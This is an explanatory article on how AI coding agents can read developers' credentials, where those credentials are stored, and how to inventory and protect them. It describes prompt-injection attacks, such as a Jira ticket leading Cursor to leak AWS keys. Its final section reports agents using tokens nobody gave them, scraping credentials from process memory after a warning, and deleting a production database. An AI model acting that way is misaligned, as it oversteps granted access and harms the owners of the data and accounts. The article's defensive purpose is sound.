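# Protecting developer credentials from AI agents: keychains, SSH keys and cloud credential files

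## Why an AI agent can read a developer's credentials

Software developers keep passwords, keys and access tokens on their own computers for code repositories, cloud accounts, package registries and servers. Many now also run an AI coding agent on the same machine. A coding agent is a language model, together with the program around it, that reads files and runs commands to do programming work. Even an agent with no flaw can usually read the developer's credentials, because of how desktop operating systems have long decided which programs may open which files. Most methods of protecting credentials from agents work around those rules.

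### Credentials and bearer secrets

A credential is any secret that proves identity to a service. Most of those on a developer's machine are bearer secrets, which work for anyone who has a copy, from any machine. The term comes from web standards. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any party in possession of it can use without proving that it also holds a cryptographic key. Passwords work the same way. Unless the service also checks something else, such as the network address, it accepts the same string from a thief as from the developer.

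A developer can log in with a private key without sending it to the service. The service stores the matching public key and accepts a login only with a signature over fresh data that only the private key can produce. Whether anyone can copy the private key depends on where it is stored. A key in an ordinary file is a bearer secret in practice, since anyone who copies the file can sign with it, although a passphrase on the file makes this harder. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) accordingly lists SSH keys, which developers use to log in to remote machines, among the bearer secrets that coding agents inherit.

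An SSH agent, which is unrelated to AI agents, is a background program that holds SSH private keys and signs data on request without revealing the keys. A client names a key and sends the data to sign, and the SSH agent returns the signature. The IETF's *Secure Shell (SSH) Agent Protocol* (2026), the internet standard for these programs, written by Damien Miller of the OpenSSH project, says this design should prevent an attacker from copying a loaded key. It may not prevent the attacker from using the key, because anyone who can reach the SSH agent can usually make it sign.

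A thief who copies a key can use it from anywhere for as long as the service accepts it, whereas one who can only request signatures has to keep access to the machine. The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* can give access tokens similar protection by tying each token to a private key, so that a stolen token is useless on its own. But as Ganesan points out, the common authorisation schemes still issue plain bearer tokens by default.

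### What a program inherits from the person who starts it

Desktop operating systems grant file access mainly by user. A program runs under the account that started it, and when it tries to open a file, the system checks that account against the file's permissions. Marking a key file "owner only" therefore blocks other accounts on the machine, but not the programs the owner runs, such as a text editor or a game. This design suited shared computers, where the danger was other users. There are exceptions: macOS requires consent before an application opens certain folders, and a keychain, the operating system's encrypted store for secrets, controls which programs may retrieve an entry. But many credentials are stored in plain files in the home directory, where only the user check applies.

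By default, a coding agent runs under the developer's own user account, like the developer's other programs. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for its terminal coding agent, says, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." IT staff at the University of Vermont write in *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* that the tool comes with no file restrictions configured, so a shell command it runs can reach authentication keys. In *Keeping secrets from Claude Code*, McCanna describes running an agent under one's own account as trusting it to be polite. His first remedy is to give the agent a separate user account, which helps because the operating system controls file access by user.

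A developer may start using an AI agent without realising that it can run scripts on their PC. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of how developers work with AI coding assistants, describes a participant who realised this in the middle of a coding session and found it alarming.

An agent can also get credentials from environment variables, the named values in which developers often put settings and secrets. A subprocess, a program that another program starts, normally receives its parent's user identity and a copy of its environment variables. *Using Bedrock with Claude Code*, by the security company Imperva, describes one case. Some developers reach Anthropic's models through Bedrock, Amazon's hosted model service, and put Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys in Claude Code's settings to authorise the model calls. Those keys become environment variables that every shell command the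 agent runs can receive. If the keys belong to an account that may only call Bedrock, this adds little risk. If they belong to an administrator, any AWS command the agent runs has an administrator's powers, even though the developer supplied the keys only to reach a model.

An AI agent inherits open login sessions in the same way. After a developer signs in with a cloud provider's command-line tool, later commands under the same account can use that session. Those commands can also reach the SSH agent, because an environment variable commonly holds its address. An AI agent may therefore be able to log in to the developer's servers even if it cannot open any key files.

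Programs that the developer did not write and may never have inspected can also inherit this access. An MCP server gives an AI agent extra tools, such as access to an issue tracker or a database, through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. Many of these servers run on the developer's machine as subprocesses of the agent, with the developer's own access. Anthropic reviews the connectors in its directory against listing criteria but does not security-audit any MCP server. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% required credentials of their own and 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, while 8.5% used OAuth, which can issue tokens with limited scope and lifetime.

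### One request, from model to file

Suppose a developer types "fix the failing deployment". The agent program sends this sentence, the project's standing instructions and the conversation so far to the model, which usually runs on a provider's servers. The model only returns text, so it cannot open a file or run a command itself. Some of that text is a tool call, which is a structured request for the agent program to carry out an action. Here the first tool call would probably be to rerun the deployment script and capture the error.

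Claude Code's permission mode determines which commands need the developer's approval. In Manual mode, the developer has to approve commands that can modify the system, but a built-in set of read-only commands runs without a prompt, including `cat`, which prints a file. According to Anthropic's documentation, these shell commands have broader read access than the agent's own file tools, which prompt the developer before reading outside the project folder. In auto mode, the default for terminal sessions in recent versions, a classifier model reviews most actions in place of the developer.

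After approval, the agent program starts a shell, the shell starts the script, and the script starts the cloud provider's command-line tool. Each of these subprocesses runs as the developer. The cloud tool opens its credential file, which contains access keys or session tokens, and logs in as usual. The model receives only the script's output, an "access denied" message, so it has not yet received any secret.

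That error makes the credential file look relevant, so the model may return a tool call to print the file and check which account the script is using. The shell runs `cat`, the operating system allows the read because the process and the file have the same owner, and the command outputs the access key as text. The agent then sends that text to the model with its next request.

No attack took place. The deployment tool needed the key to work and the model did not need to see it, but user-based permissions cannot express that difference, so the operating system treated both reads of the file the same way.

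### Three readers

The agent in that story read too much while trying to help. An agent steered by prompt injection and malware running as the same user are also likely to read a credential file on a developer's machine. A control that stops one of these three may not stop another.

An agent that is only trying to finish its task can read more than it needs, even without an attacker. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) calls such agents "benign but fallible". Goel gave an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 five tools and ran it ten times in each of four scenarios, first without defences and then with them. In a task that needed only file reading and writing, the undefended agent still used the shell in 40% of runs. In the scenario with secrets in environment variables, every undefended run ended in unsafe behaviour. Ten runs of a scenario designed to show a risk are weak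 evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary work, and newer models may behave differently.

In a prompt injection, an agent follows instructions that someone has planted in material it reads, such as a web page, an issue report or the source code of a dependency. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, call this indirect injection, to distinguish it from malicious text added to the user's own input, and describe a variant that hides instructions in the names or descriptions of tools. Prompt injection works because a language model receives the developer's request and the contents of a file as one stream of text. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), it exploits the model's inability to separate the user's instructions from instructions embedded in data, whereas older attacks such as SQL injection exploit a logic flaw in a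 program.

An attacker who steers an agent chooses what it looks for. This is often a credential to send elsewhere, though using the credential on the spot may serve the attacker just as well. The attacker controls only text that the agent reads, and so depends on the agent's access and on some way to send data out. The programmer Simon Willison calls the dangerous combination of private data, untrusted content and a means of sending data out the "lethal trifecta", a term that obormot adopts in *Honeypots for AI Agents*. Human approval can stop such an attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a case in which a ticket in the issue tracker Jira led the coding agent Cursor to leak AWS credentials from the user's machine, but only where the developer had turned off confirmation prompts.

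Malware running as the same user, such as the install script of a compromised package, tries to collect every credential it can find quickly. It can read the files itself, so rules inside the agent don't stop it. Some malware has instead invoked AI tools already installed on the victim's machine to search for secrets. A malicious MCP server counts as malware if its own code opens the credential file, and as prompt injection if its tool description persuades the agent to open it.

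The table compares the main kinds of control for each of the three readers. "Sandbox" here means that the operating system limits which files and network addresses a process can reach.

| Control | Well-meaning agent | Agent steered by prompt injection | Malware running as the same user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction to leave secrets alone | Lowers the odds of a read | Competes with the attacker's text | No effect |
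| Approval prompt | Works if the developer reads it | Works if the developer also spots the trick | No effect |
| Sandbox around the agent | Blocks reads of files it excludes | Blocks the same reads, but not misuse of services the agent may still reach | No effect on malware outside the sandbox |
| Fewer or shorter-lived credentials | Less to find | Less to steal | Less to steal |
| Key that signs without leaving its store | No copy reaches the model | No copy to send; use remains possible | No copy to send; use remains possible |
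| Decoy credential | May raise an alert | May raise an alert | May raise an alert |

People disagree about how well the measures in the upper rows work. Obormot regards path blacklists and instructions as largely moot because an agent intent on its goal will find a way around them. He cites Anthropic's tests of models in simulated companies, but that setting differs from a coding agent trying to fix a broken build, so "moot" seems too strong for a well-meaning agent. His case is better for an agent steered by malicious content, since Ganesan notes that safeguards running inside the agent are exposed to whatever content subverts it. Sandboxes avoid this problem because they run outside the agent, and Anthropic's *Claude Code sandboxing* claims that they fully isolate even a successful injection. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) cautions that a sandbox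 can protect the host and still leave the agent able to misuse remote services through credentials it legitimately holds.

### Where a secret can go from the model's context

The context is the text a model works from at each step. In Claude Code, it includes the conversation, the contents of files and the output of commands. A credential can enter the context, and be copied from there, without anyone opening a credential file. For example, a failing tool may print one in its error message, which Goel lists as indirect secret exposure.

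The first copy of the secret goes to the model provider, unless the model runs locally. Providers have their own protections (Anthropic describes limited retention periods and restricted access to session data), but how long the copy persists depends on the provider's policy.

Claude Code writes each message, tool call and result to a plaintext session file in the developer's home directory, so that the developer can resume or rewind the work. If an agent's command retrieves a password from the keychain and prints it, the password is also saved in that file, which any program running as the developer can open, including malware. Resuming the session reloads the old conversation, which may include the password.

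The model can also copy a credential into the files it writes. A key that appeared in an error message may end up in a configuration file or a test, and from there in a shared repository. Ganesan cites a survey that found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets on public GitHub in 2025. The survey also found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 were valid. These totals do not show how many of the secrets were put there by agents, since people were already committing keys by accident long before agents existed.

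Finally, an outgoing request can include the secret, for example as an argument to an MCP server or as part of a web address. Jones and Hardt advised against putting tokens in web addresses in 2012 because the addresses are very likely to be logged. A developer who finds a key in a session file can delete that file, but not the copies sent elsewhere. Revoking the key at the service makes every copy useless.

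## Where developer credentials are stored and how to list them

Developers can revoke only the keys they know about, and most have more than they remember because many tools save a credential during login without showing them the file. But these files are in the same few places on nearly every machine. StepSecurity's *Credentials*, the documentation for a product that inventories developer machines, lists the locations for thirteen sources and warns that malware in compromised packages checks a similar list.

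### Credentials in ordinary files

Most of the paths in the table come from StepSecurity, but the entries for the Azure tool, cloud session caches, `.env` files and shell history are additions. A `~` stands for the user's home directory, which is `%USERPROFILE%` on Windows. `%APPDATA%` is a folder inside it for application data.

| Credential | macOS and Linux | Windows | Form on disk | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
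| SSH private keys | `~/.ssh` | `%USERPROFILE%\.ssh` | Plain text, unless the key has a passphrase or needs a hardware device | None |
| AWS access keys | `~/.aws/credentials`, sometimes `~/.aws/config` | Same names in `%USERPROFILE%\.aws` | Plain text | None for long-term keys |
| AWS session caches | `~/.aws/sso/cache`, `~/.aws/cli/cache` | Same folders in `%USERPROFILE%\.aws` | Plain text | Usually hours |
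| Google application default credentials | `~/.config/gcloud/application_default_credentials.json` | `%APPDATA%\gcloud\application_default_credentials.json` | Plain text | Often none |
| Google Cloud tool's own login | `~/.config/gcloud/credentials.db` | `%APPDATA%\gcloud\credentials.db` | Unencrypted database | Often none |
| Azure tool's login | `~/.azure/msal_token_cache.json` | `%USERPROFILE%\.azure\msal_token_cache.bin` | Plain text; encrypted on Windows | About 90 days without use |
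| Kubernetes configuration | `~/.kube/config` | `%USERPROFILE%\.kube\config` | Mostly plain text | Varies by type |
| Git credential store | `~/.git-credentials` | `%USERPROFILE%\.git-credentials` | Plain text | Set by the service |
| GitHub command-line login | `~/.config/gh/hosts.yml`, or the keychain | `%APPDATA%\GitHub CLI\hosts.yml`, or Credential Manager | Plain text if in the file | None while in use |
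| npm token | `~/.npmrc` | `%USERPROFILE%\.npmrc` | Plain text | Set when the token is created |
| `.env` files | Project folders | Project folders | Plain text | Usually none |
| Shell history | `~/.bash_history`, `~/.zsh_history` | PowerShell's `ConsoleHost_history.txt` | Plain text | That of whatever secret it contains |

Few of these files have any protection beyond their permissions. StepSecurity labels private keys "Protected" only if they are secured by encryption, a passphrase or hardware, and in practice these are mostly SSH keys. It also lists plain-text tokens for the container tool Docker (`~/.docker/config.json`), the Python package index (`~/.pypirc`), the infrastructure tool Terraform (`~/.terraform.d/credentials.tfrc.json`) and the secrets manager Vault (`~/.vault-token`), as well as passwords in `~/.netrc`, which several network tools share.

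The expiry column needs care because a cloud login usually produces two tokens with different lifetimes. The tool sends an access token with each request, which typically expires after about an hour. It also keeps a much longer-lasting refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens so that the developer doesn't have to log in again. A thief who copies the whole file usually gets both. Google's application default credentials, which programs on the machine use to call Google Cloud, normally contain a refresh token with no fixed end date, although an organisation can force periodic logins. The same file may instead contain a key for a service account (an account for software), and such a key doesn't expire by default.

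AWS issues long-term access keys, which work until someone deactivates them, and temporary credentials, which expire after a set time. Long-term key IDs start with `AKIA` and temporary ones with `ASIA`. The ID isn't secret, so a person making an inventory can tell the two types apart without looking at the secret key. Developers who sign in through a browser may have no `credentials` file but still have an active administrator session in one of the cache folders.

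A Kubernetes configuration file can contain a token, a client certificate with its private key, or the name of a helper program that fetches a credential when needed. Managed clusters at the large cloud providers typically use a helper, so their users need to protect the cloud login. Kubernetes cannot revoke a single client certificate, so anyone who steals one with its key can authenticate as the same identity until it expires, often a year after issue. The administrator's main remedy is to remove that identity's permissions.

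Git writes to `~/.git-credentials` only if the developer has chosen its plain-text helper. Other helpers use the operating system's store. GitHub's command-line tool tries the operating system's store first and falls back to `hosts.yml`. The tool can print its token on request, so moving the token into the keychain doesn't protect it from an agent that can run the tool. For Macs, Netwrix's *Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets* (2026) gives a different folder for `hosts.yml`, under `~/Library/Application Support/gh`. Checking both folders takes a few seconds.

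An `.npmrc` file may name an environment variable in place of the token. The secret is then stored wherever the developer sets that variable, often in a shell startup file such as `~/.zshrc`, which is also plain text. A program may also load its settings and passwords from a `.env` file in its project when it starts. These files have no standard location, a project can have several (`.env.local`, `.env.backup`), and they remain in projects that nobody has opened for years. A token typed into a command stays in the shell history file until someone removes it. PowerShell tries to leave out lines containing words such as "password", and zsh skips commands that begin with a space only if the developer has turned that option on.

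### SSH keys and their passphrases

SSH keys are the only common credential files that a developer can encrypt without installing anything. The standard key generator asks for a passphrase but accepts an empty one. If the developer sets a passphrase, the generator uses a deliberately slow function to derive an encryption key from it and encrypts the private part of the file. Someone who steals the file then has to guess the passphrase, but they can make unlimited attempts on their own hardware, so a short passphrase gives little protection. In the current OpenSSH format, encrypted and unencrypted keys begin with the same line, so that line doesn't show whether a key has a passphrase.

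Hardware can keep the private key out of the file. OpenSSH key types whose names end in `-sk` store only a handle on disk, which can't be used unless the matching security key is plugged in. On a Mac, the app Secretive creates SSH keys inside the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that signs data but doesn't export keys.

Developers load an SSH key into an SSH agent so that they don't have to type the passphrase for every connection. The key file on disk stays encrypted, so malware that copies `~/.ssh` still has to guess the passphrase. But any program that can reach the SSH agent, normally including an AI coding agent, can use the loaded key without knowing the passphrase. How long this lasts depends on the system. macOS can save the passphrase in the keychain and reload the key on demand, and the SSH agent in Windows keeps loaded keys across restarts. With either setup, the key may have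 been unlocked since the developer set it up.

### How the macOS keychain releases an entry

Apple's *Access Control Lists* describes how macOS decides whether a program may read an entry outside the iCloud keychain. Each entry has a list that pairs operations, such as decrypting, with the apps trusted to perform them. When an app tries to read a password, the following happens:

1. macOS looks for an item in the list that covers the operation. If there is none, it refuses.
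2. If the list names the app as trusted for that operation, macOS releases the password without asking the user.
3. If it doesn't, macOS asks the user, who can choose Deny, Allow or Always Allow.
4. Always Allow adds the app to the trusted list, so that later reads go through silently.

A program that saves a password can set its own list of trusted apps. If it doesn't, macOS applies a default much like the one in Apple's *SecAccessCreate(_:_:_:)*, which lets only the app that created the entry decrypt or export it without a prompt. Any attempt to change the list also brings up a prompt. Since macOS 10.13.1, the user has to type the keychain password before an app can join the list, according to Apple's *SecACLCopyContents(_:_:_:_:)*.

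These rules work much better for desktop apps, which each have their own identity, than for command-line tools, where the "app" that macOS trusts may be a general-purpose program. If a Python script saves a password, macOS trusts the Python interpreter, and any other script run by the same interpreter can read the password without prompting the user.

Expert Insights' *Disputed Research Suggests Claude Code CLI Leaks Credentials On macOS* (2026) describes a dispute over whether Claude Code exposes its keychain entry to other programs. The security firm Silverfort found that Claude Code creates the entry with Apple's `security` command-line tool and sets no access rules of its own, so the trusted app is `security`, which any process can run. Silverfort says that a program running as the developer can obtain the login, including its long-lived refresh token and the tokens for connected MCP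 servers, without a password or Touch ID prompt. Claude Desktop ties its entry to the signed application, so a read by another program triggers a prompt.

Anthropic closed the report within 19 minutes as outside the scope of its vulnerability programme. According to Silverfort, Anthropic argued that processes running as the user already have the user's full trust, and that malicious code could wait for Claude Code to use the token or capture the password when the user types it into a prompt. That argument holds for malware that stays on the machine, but an install script that runs once has no time to wait, and a keychain prompt would stop it or at least reveal it. The same is true of an AI agent under prompt injection, because the developer supervising it would see the unexpected keychain prompt. Anthropic did say that it was tracking a tighter access rule as an extra layer of defence.

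Macs also have a better keychain, but command-line tools can't easily use it. Apple's technical note *TN3137* explains that macOS has an older file-based keychain, which programs get by default, and a "data protection" keychain that came from the iPhone. The data protection keychain identifies a program by entitlements in its code signature, and it is the only one that lets a program require Touch ID for an entry or keep a key in the Secure Enclave. To use it, a program needs a provisioning profile inside an app-like bundle, which command-line tools don't normally have. Developers can wrap a tool in a dummy bundle, but few seem to do so, which is probably why so many developer credentials on Macs depend on the older keychain's access lists.

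### How Windows and Linux release an entry

Windows Credential Manager stores passwords and tokens for the logged-in user. It encrypts them with the Data Protection API (DPAPI), which programs can also call directly, as the Azure tool does for its token cache. Windows creates a random master key for each user and keeps it in the user's profile, encrypted with a key derived from the user's login password. Logging in makes the master key available. A program can then request an entry from that user's store by name, and Windows decrypts it and returns the secret. Windows checks only the user account, not which program is reading, and the user usually sees nothing.

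A program that calls DPAPI directly can add an extra secret, which is then needed to decrypt the data. But the program has to store that secret somewhere, and other programs running as the same user can usually read it there. Windows withholds some entries, such as saved passwords for company domain accounts, from ordinary programs, but developer tools save their passwords and tokens as generic credentials, which Windows returns to any process running as the same user.

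On Linux desktops the counterpart is the Secret Service, a standard interface that GNOME Keyring, KDE's wallet and the password manager KeePassXC implement. It groups entries into collections and normally locks or unlocks a whole collection at once. A program searches for an entry by attributes such as the service name and the account. If the entry is in a locked collection, the program requests an unlock and the user sees a password prompt. Otherwise the program gets the secret immediately. Most desktops unlock the default collection at login with the login password, so users rarely see the prompt, and GNOME Keyring then gives secrets to any program in the session that requests them. KeePassXC has a setting that makes it ask the user before each release of a secret.

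An unlocked store is still better than a text file against some thefts. Its encryption protects credentials on a stolen laptop that is switched off, in a copied backup, or in files collected by a scraping program. It does little against a program that runs as the developer and requests the entry in the normal way. Netwrix writes that any process with the user's permissions can get the keychain key that VS Code uses to encrypt its extensions' secrets. That fits Windows and most Linux desktops, but on a Mac, Apple's default rule would prompt the user if an unrelated program requested the key, though perhaps not if the request came from a malicious extension running as part of VS Code.

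Many tools store credentials in a file when they can't find a credential store, as is common on servers and in containers. Grafana's *Keychain credential storage* describes how the company's `gcx` command-line tool does this. Normally, `gcx` puts tokens in the operating system's store, and its configuration file contains only a reference tied to the file's own path, so a copy at another path can't be used to retrieve the token. If there is no store, `gcx` saves the token in plain text in a configuration file that only its owner can access. A tool that supports the keychain may therefore still keep its token in a plain text file on a particular machine.

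### The logins of the AI tools themselves

An AI coding agent adds new credentials to the machine, including its own login to the model provider. According to Anthropic's *Authentication*, Claude Code stores this login in the keychain on macOS, in `~/.claude/.credentials.json` with owner-only permissions on Linux, and in the same file under the user's profile on Windows. SecretSpec's *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext* quotes a version of that documentation in which Claude Code also uses the plain-text file on a Mac when the keychain is unavailable.

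SecretSpec also logged in to several remote MCP servers with Claude Code 2.1.257 and found their access tokens in the Linux file, next to the tool's own login. Any program that reads the file can therefore get access to every service the developer has connected that way. SecretSpec makes a competing way of storing secrets, so it has an interest in this finding, but the finding agrees with Anthropic's own description of the file. Netwrix reports that when developers run Linux inside Windows through the Windows Subsystem for Linux, the Windows user's files, including the credentials file, appear in Linux with permissions that let everyone read them.

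Anthropic also offers a one-year token for scripts and build servers. The command that creates the token prints it but doesn't save it, so any saved copy is one the developer made, typically by pasting it into a startup file or a `.env` file. Netwrix advises treating this token like a root password. That seems too strong for the token alone, since Anthropic limits it to model use and says it can't open a remote-control session.

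OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, keeps its login either in the operating system's credential store or in plain text in `~/.codex/auth.json`. OpenAI's *Authentication* documents the setting that chooses between them, `cli_auth_credentials_store`. The value `keyring` selects the credential store, while `auto` uses that store if it can and the file otherwise. Codex renews its tokens during use, so a login can last longer than any single token in the file. OpenAI's instructions for machines without a browser include copying `auth.json` from another computer, which works because anyone who has the file can use the login.

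According to Netwrix, GitHub Copilot's command-line tool uses the system's credential store and falls back to a plain-text file on Linux machines without one. The coding assistant Continue by default keeps each model provider's API key in plain text in `~/.continue/config.json`. NVIDIA's *Where does an AI coding agent store its API keys* (2026) describes no keychain option for NemoClaw, the company's software for running agents. NemoClaw writes credentials in plain text to `~/.nemoclaw/credentials.json` and relies on file permissions to protect them.

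### MCP configuration files

When an AI tool starts a local MCP server, it reads any credential the server needs from a configuration file and passes it to the server. *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* (Winterford, Vakil and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a GitHub server that stops with an error unless the file supplies a personal access token. Each additional server adds its own secret, so one file may hold a GitHub token, a chat token and a database password.

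The table lists the usual credential locations for four agents, mostly from Kramer's (2026) mapping in *Blacklight*, and the folders that hold their session transcripts. On Windows, the same paths apply under the user profile.

| Tool | MCP configuration | Session transcripts and prompt history |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `~/.claude.json`, and `.mcp.json` in a project | `~/.claude/projects`, `~/.claude/history.jsonl` |
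| Codex | `~/.codex/config.toml` | `~/.codex/sessions`, `~/.codex/archived_sessions`, `~/.codex/history.jsonl` |
| Cursor | `~/.cursor/mcp.json` | `~/.cursor/chats`, `~/.cursor/prompt_history.json` |
| Antigravity CLI (Google) | `~/.gemini/antigravity-cli/mcp_config.json` | `~/.gemini/antigravity-cli/conversations` |

Claude Desktop, the chat application, has its own configuration file, `claude_desktop_config.json`. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) found that this file's permissions on a Mac allowed every user of the machine to read it, and Winterford and colleagues saw the same permissions on the default files of Claude Desktop, Cursor and VS Code. This may matter less than it sounds, because a program also needs permission to pass through each folder above a file, and macOS normally closes a user's Library folder, which contains this file, to other accounts.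 Tightening the file's permissions takes a few seconds and is worth doing, but it doesn't protect against an agent or malware that runs as the developer.

Copies are a bigger worry. Winterford and colleagues point out that backups include these files unless someone excludes the folder, and that a secret passed to an MCP server in a container is visible in the container's metadata. Claude Code's `.mcp.json` is meant to be shared with a team through Git, so any token in it is shared too. Ganesan's figure of 24,008 secrets in public MCP configuration files comes from GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), which found that 2,117 of them (8.8%) were valid. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) lists Google API keys as the largest group of valid secrets at 19.2%, followed by PostgreSQL connection strings at 14%. The rest of the top five were keys for web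 search and scraping services.

A leaked search key mostly costs its owner money, but a leaked database connection string usually contains the password and may expose customer data. The survey covers only published files, so it doesn't measure how many such secrets are in private repositories or on laptops. GitGuardian says one cause is that popular setup guides recommend pasting API keys straight into the configuration, which applies to private files too. Netwrix cites a count by the security company Trend Micro in which 48% of 19,402 MCP servers recommended plain-text storage.

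### Transcripts and saved approvals

Claude Code and some other agents save their sessions on disk. Kramer lists what such transcripts can contain: credentials that the developer mentioned in a prompt, commands with credentials in them, and debugging output. For an inventory, this means that a secret may be on disk in a place not intended for storing secrets. For example, after a developer moves a production password from a `.env` file into a vault, the transcript of an agent that read the old file may still contain the password.

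Permission settings can also contain secrets. When a developer permanently approves a shell command, the agent saves the command's text, including any token in it, so that it can recognise the command next time. *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)*, from bdtechtalks, reports on credentials saved this way in Claude Code's local settings. These settings are in a hidden `.claude` folder inside the project, so a build tool that packages the whole directory can publish them with the code.

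### Listing credentials without copying them

A careless inventory of credentials creates another copy of each one. AI agents are particularly unsuited to this job because they copy the contents of any file they open into their context and transcript. A script or scanner that reports only each credential's location and type avoids this.

StepSecurity describes rules for such a scan that also work for a single laptop. The scanner visits exact paths, reads only enough of each file to see whether it contains a credential and whether anything protects it, and stores no part of the value, not even a hash. It counts individual credentials as well as files, because one AWS file with two profiles has two keys to revoke. It ignores files that only point to a keychain or an environment variable. If it can't read a file, it records the check as incomplete, because the file may still contain a credential.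 On macOS, such a scanner needs Full Disk Access to read several of these locations.

A scan has to check more than the default paths, because developers move files. `AWS_SHARED_CREDENTIALS_FILE`, `KUBECONFIG`, `DOCKER_CONFIG` and similar environment variables change where tools look for these files, and `KUBECONFIG` can list several files at once. `CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR` changes where Claude Code stores its login on Linux and Windows. The scan has to read these variables from the developer's own session. If it runs as an administrator, it reads the administrator's settings instead and may report no credentials when the developer has some.

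StepSecurity's thirteen sources leave out `.env` files, shell history and the AI tools' folders, so these need a separate search. Searching by file name finds most `.env` files. A secret scanner with redacted output is the practical choice for history and transcripts, where a secret can be anywhere in the text. Some scanners also test each key against its provider to see whether it still works, but this sends the key over the network and may set off alerts at the provider.

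You can list the entries in the system credential stores without revealing their secrets. Apple's *Keychain data protection* explains that macOS encrypts an entry's descriptive details and its secret with separate keys so that searches are fast. The Keychain Access app shows the entries by name, though Apple notes that, of the items in the data protection keychain, the app shows only passwords. On Windows, `cmdkey /list` prints the names of saved entries without the passwords, and GNOME's Passwords and Keys app does the same on Linux. `ssh-add -l` shows which keys are loaded in the SSH agent. For environment variables, listing the names is usually enough to spot the ones worth checking.

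### An example inventory

The laptop in this example is a fictional MacBook. Its owner is a developer at a small online shop who uses Claude Code and Cursor and maintains an open-source npm package. "Order" is the order in which to deal with each credential.

| Credential | Place | Protection | Lifetime | What it opens | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS access key from an old tutorial | `~/.aws/credentials` | None | No expiry | The production account, as administrator | 1 |
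| Production database password | `~/.cursor/mcp.json`, with a copy in `~/.claude/projects` | None | No expiry | Customer records | 2 |
| npm publishing token | `~/.npmrc` | None | 60 days left | New releases of the package | 3 |
| GitHub personal access token | `~/.zsh_history` | None | No expiry | All the shop's repositories | 4 |
| SSH key without a passphrase | `~/.ssh` | None | No expiry | Two test servers | 5 |
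| Claude Code login | Keychain | Readable through `security` without a prompt | Renewable until revoked | Claude account and three MCP services | 6 |
| SSH key with a passphrase | `~/.ssh`, loaded in the SSH agent | Encrypted file; any of the user's programs can request signatures | No expiry | The web server | 7 |
| Google application default credentials | `~/.config/gcloud` | None | Renewable until revoked | An empty trial project | 8 |
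| AWS browser-login session | `~/.aws/sso/cache` | None | Ends tonight | Read-only access to test data | 9 |

The administrator key ranks first because it could do the most damage, has the least protection, and is no longer needed by anyone. The developer should change the database password before cleaning up the files, since that makes the copies in the transcript and any backup useless. Although the npm token will expire, it ranks above the GitHub token because a malicious release would run on the machines of people outside the company. A maintainer whose package has thousands of users might well rank the npm token first.

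The order doesn't depend on the protection column alone. The AWS session is as easy to copy as the administrator key, but it ranks lower because a copy expires tonight and gives access to very little. The web server's SSH key is better protected than the AWS session but ranks above it, because an agent that can request a signature can change the live site.

The hardest column to fill in is usually "What it opens". The file doesn't contain that information, and the developer may have forgotten, but the service that issued the credential can often show its permissions and when it was last used. A key that hasn't been used for a year can usually be removed immediately. A key belongs near the top of the list for as long as nobody can find out what it opens.

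## How agents and malware have read these credentials

Any program that searched the example laptop could have read most of its credentials. Since 2025, AI companies, researchers and investigators have documented such searches on real machines. The best evidence about well-meaning agents comes from AI companies' reports on their own staff's sessions. The evidence on prompt injection is mostly researchers' demonstrations. The evidence on malware includes thousands of stolen secrets, which can be counted because some thieves posted them publicly.

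### Agents that used credentials nobody gave them

Anthropic's staff use its models before release and report surprising behaviour. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's report on how it tested the model, describes a session in which someone asked the agent to open a pull request on GitHub. The agent wasn't logged in. Instead of asking the person to log in, it searched, found a GitHub personal access token that had ended up on an internal system, and used it. According to Anthropic, the model was aware that the token belonged to someone else.

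In another session, the agent needed to search Anthropic's internal knowledge base but had no tool for doing so. It found a Slack token on the computer it was running on and used the token to post a question to a chatbot in a public channel from the employee's account. Anthropic had deliberately given the agent broad permissions on that computer, so no access control failed.

The system card gives no rate for this behaviour. Staff sent in hundreds of observations of all kinds, and a monitoring model that checked about 10% of the agent's actions found "occasional" similar incidents. An Anthropic engineering post describes a case from the company's incident log in which an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal compute cluster. People often share such clusters, so uploading the token can leak it even if the agent never uses it.

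Anthropic (2026) reports that early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, a later and more capable model, searched the low-level data that Linux exposes about running programs. In several cases they took credentials from other programs' memory, including logins for messaging services, source control and Anthropic's own API. Anthropic had intentionally withheld these credentials, and some attempts came after Claude Code had warned the model not to work around the obstacle. Moving a secret out of a file may therefore not be enough if the agent can inspect the program that uses it. Only some Linux distributions restrict such inspection by default.

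Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents with Mythos Preview, many of them unrelated to credentials. Nearly all involved earlier versions, and the company changed the model's training in response. It believes the model was trying to finish its task by unwanted means and had no hidden goal. Anthropic says the final version is greatly improved, but the tendency does not seem to have disappeared completely.

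According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an agent destroyed the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when a credential didn't match. The agent searched unrelated files and found a root-level API token for Railway, the company's hosting provider. With a single command, it deleted the production database and the backups stored on the same volume. The company's founder, Crane, blames both Cursor and Railway in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He has an interest in sharing out the blame, but he has a point about the token. If it had been limited to the test environment, the agent could have made the same mistake without touching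 customers' data.

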